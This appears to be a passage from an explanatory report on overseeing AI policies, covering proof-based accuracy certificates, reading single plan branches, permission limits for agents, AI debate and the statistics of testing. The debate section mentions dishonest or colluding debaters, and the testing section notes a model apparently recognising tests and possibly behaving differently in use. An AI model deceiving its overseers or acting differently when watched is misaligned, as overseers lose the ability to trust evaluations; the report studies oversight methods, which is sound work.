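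| Proof | Knowledge used | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None; runs every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's division into three paths, and the unimportance of the numbers' order | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | More of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | More of the mechanism | 2 million | 34.9% |

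The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It is shorter because it considers only inputs with at most three different numbers. The researchers understood the model's mechanism well enough to extend the result to all other inputs.

All four rows describe the same networks. The proved accuracy drops because the account of the mechanism is slightly incomplete, and a proof must be based on the worst case for anything left out. Suppose the account omits 100 small effects, each able to shift the network's output by up to 0.1 in either direction. If the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically 1 or less. The proof must cover the case where they all push the same way, for a total of 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the network is almost never wrong, but the proof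 fails. Gross and colleagues found that such leftovers compound from one part of the network to the next, and they consider this a key obstacle to using the method.

Certificates therefore still require an understanding of the network, at least for properties that cover all inputs. In these experiments, shorter proofs required more understanding, and more accurate accounts of the mechanism gave better guarantees. But a program can use such an account without any person reading it, so reviewers might still not understand the network.

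The method can also test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to turn any account of a network's mechanism into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's performance. A wrong or vague account gives a poor guarantee or a long calculation, however convincing it sounds, so the method could catch errors in written explanations that readers miss. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have continued this line of work.

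### Reading one branch and approving limits

A reviewer can read a small part of a plan that is too large to read whole. In the plan with 10 observations per step and 20 steps, a single path has 20 nodes. The reviewer picks an observation, runs the network to get its action, and repeats this at each step. At ten seconds per node, reading the path takes about three minutes.

Reviewers would start with the most likely paths and those where a mistake would do the most harm. This works well if they can guess where the mistakes are. Otherwise, they would read only about 1,000 of the 10^19 paths in a week and a half of full-time work.

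They could also approve limits instead of actions, as employers do with staff. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) suggests this for AI agents. In its example, a travel assistant may rebook a domestic trip on its own if the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It has to ask about anything else. Anyone can read these rules in a minute, and if separate software enforces them, they hold no matter what the network does.

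However, a series of permitted actions may add up to a forbidden one. A company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both in one transaction. Under the travel rules, ten rebookings at 190 each would cost 1,900 without any of them breaking the limit. Armesto and Kolb therefore add conditions on whole sequences, which makes the rules longer and harder to get right. They also point out that rules people can inspect aren't necessarily good rules. They have designed tests for their proposed framework but have not run them.

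### Letting two systems argue over a single path

A reviewer who reads only one branch of a plan has to know which one to read. In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, AI systems search for that branch. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge decides which is right.

Suppose the first system claims that a robot can always get out of a burning building within 20 steps, whatever its sensors report. The second system names an observation, and the first replies with an action. They continue for 20 rounds, and the judge checks whether the robot got out. The second system can force a failure if the claim is false, but not if it is true, because the first then has a good reply to every observation. The judge follows one path of 20 actions instead of examining 10^19 actions.

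*The Oversight Game* (2025) gives the general result that, with optimal play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, even though the judge has only polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge working alone could handle only problems in P, and a judge who checks evidence supplied by a single adviser could handle only those in NP. Experts believe PSPACE is much larger than either.

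For a fixed network, one critic may be enough. The critic only has to name the observations where it thinks the network acts harmfully, since the judge can run the network on them to see what it does. A second debater helps when the judge can't tell whether an action is harmful and needs to hear it defended.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Both sides must play optimally, which may take more computation than anyone has. The judge must get the last step right, and the debaters must not collude. A dishonest debater can also break a false claim into, say, 1,000 plausible steps. The opponent may know that one step is wrong but not which one, and a random challenge would succeed one time in 1,000. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits Brown-Cohen and colleagues with progress on this problem. In their version, one system breaks the claim into parts, and the other estimates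 how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the flaw.

Experiments with real judges have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people judged questions about scientific and technological discoveries that required expert knowledge. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Accuracy on related subtopics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this is no evidence of an effect (p = 1.0). Weaker AI models did not improve as judges.

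*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), though, found that AI judges did better than people on claims about COVID-19. After debates, models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also found that debate helped weak judges, but their task was to decide which answers to reward during training. It cites earlier research on four oversight games, in which debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system under review, but every method succeeded less often as that system got stronger.

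These studies asked judges about facts and answers, not branches of a plan. Even so, human judges who are wrong about 42% of the time after hearing both sides are far less reliable than the judge in the theorem.

### What tests can establish

Testing needs no access to the policy's internals and no specification of the world, only a way of recognising failures. If a policy fails in a fraction p of situations, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

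(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. At a rate of one in a million, a robot that makes one decision per second would still fail about every 12 days.

For average performance, random sampling can support a higher accuracy figure than proof. If one of the number-comparing networks made eight errors on 10,000 random inputs, we could be 95% confident that its accuracy was above 99.8%, whereas the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 70.2%. But sampling can easily miss rare disasters. If a collision happens once in 20 million runs, as in some of Bak and Tran's simulations, a million test runs have a 95% chance of including none.

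The trials have to be independent. Steps within a run depend on one another, so 100 runs of 30 steps each count as 100 trials, not 3,000, if the runs are independent. If none of those runs has a failure, the tester can put an upper bound of about 3% on the share of runs that do.

The bound also applies only to the mix of situations that the tester sampled. If no situation comes up more than r times as often in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most r times the tested rate. With 3,000 clean trials and r = 20, the limit is 2% instead of 0.1%. If a situation that comes up in use could never have come up in testing, r is infinite and the trials give no limit. The same problem arises if a model can recognise a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 apparently did in some cases, because it may then behave differently in use. An opponent who looks for a bad branch isn't drawing situations at random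 either, and can trigger a one-in-a-billion failure every time.

Clean trials of a policy don't count as evidence for a repaired version. If the policy fails on trial 2,900 and engineers retrain it, they have a new policy, and the count of clean trials starts again from zero.
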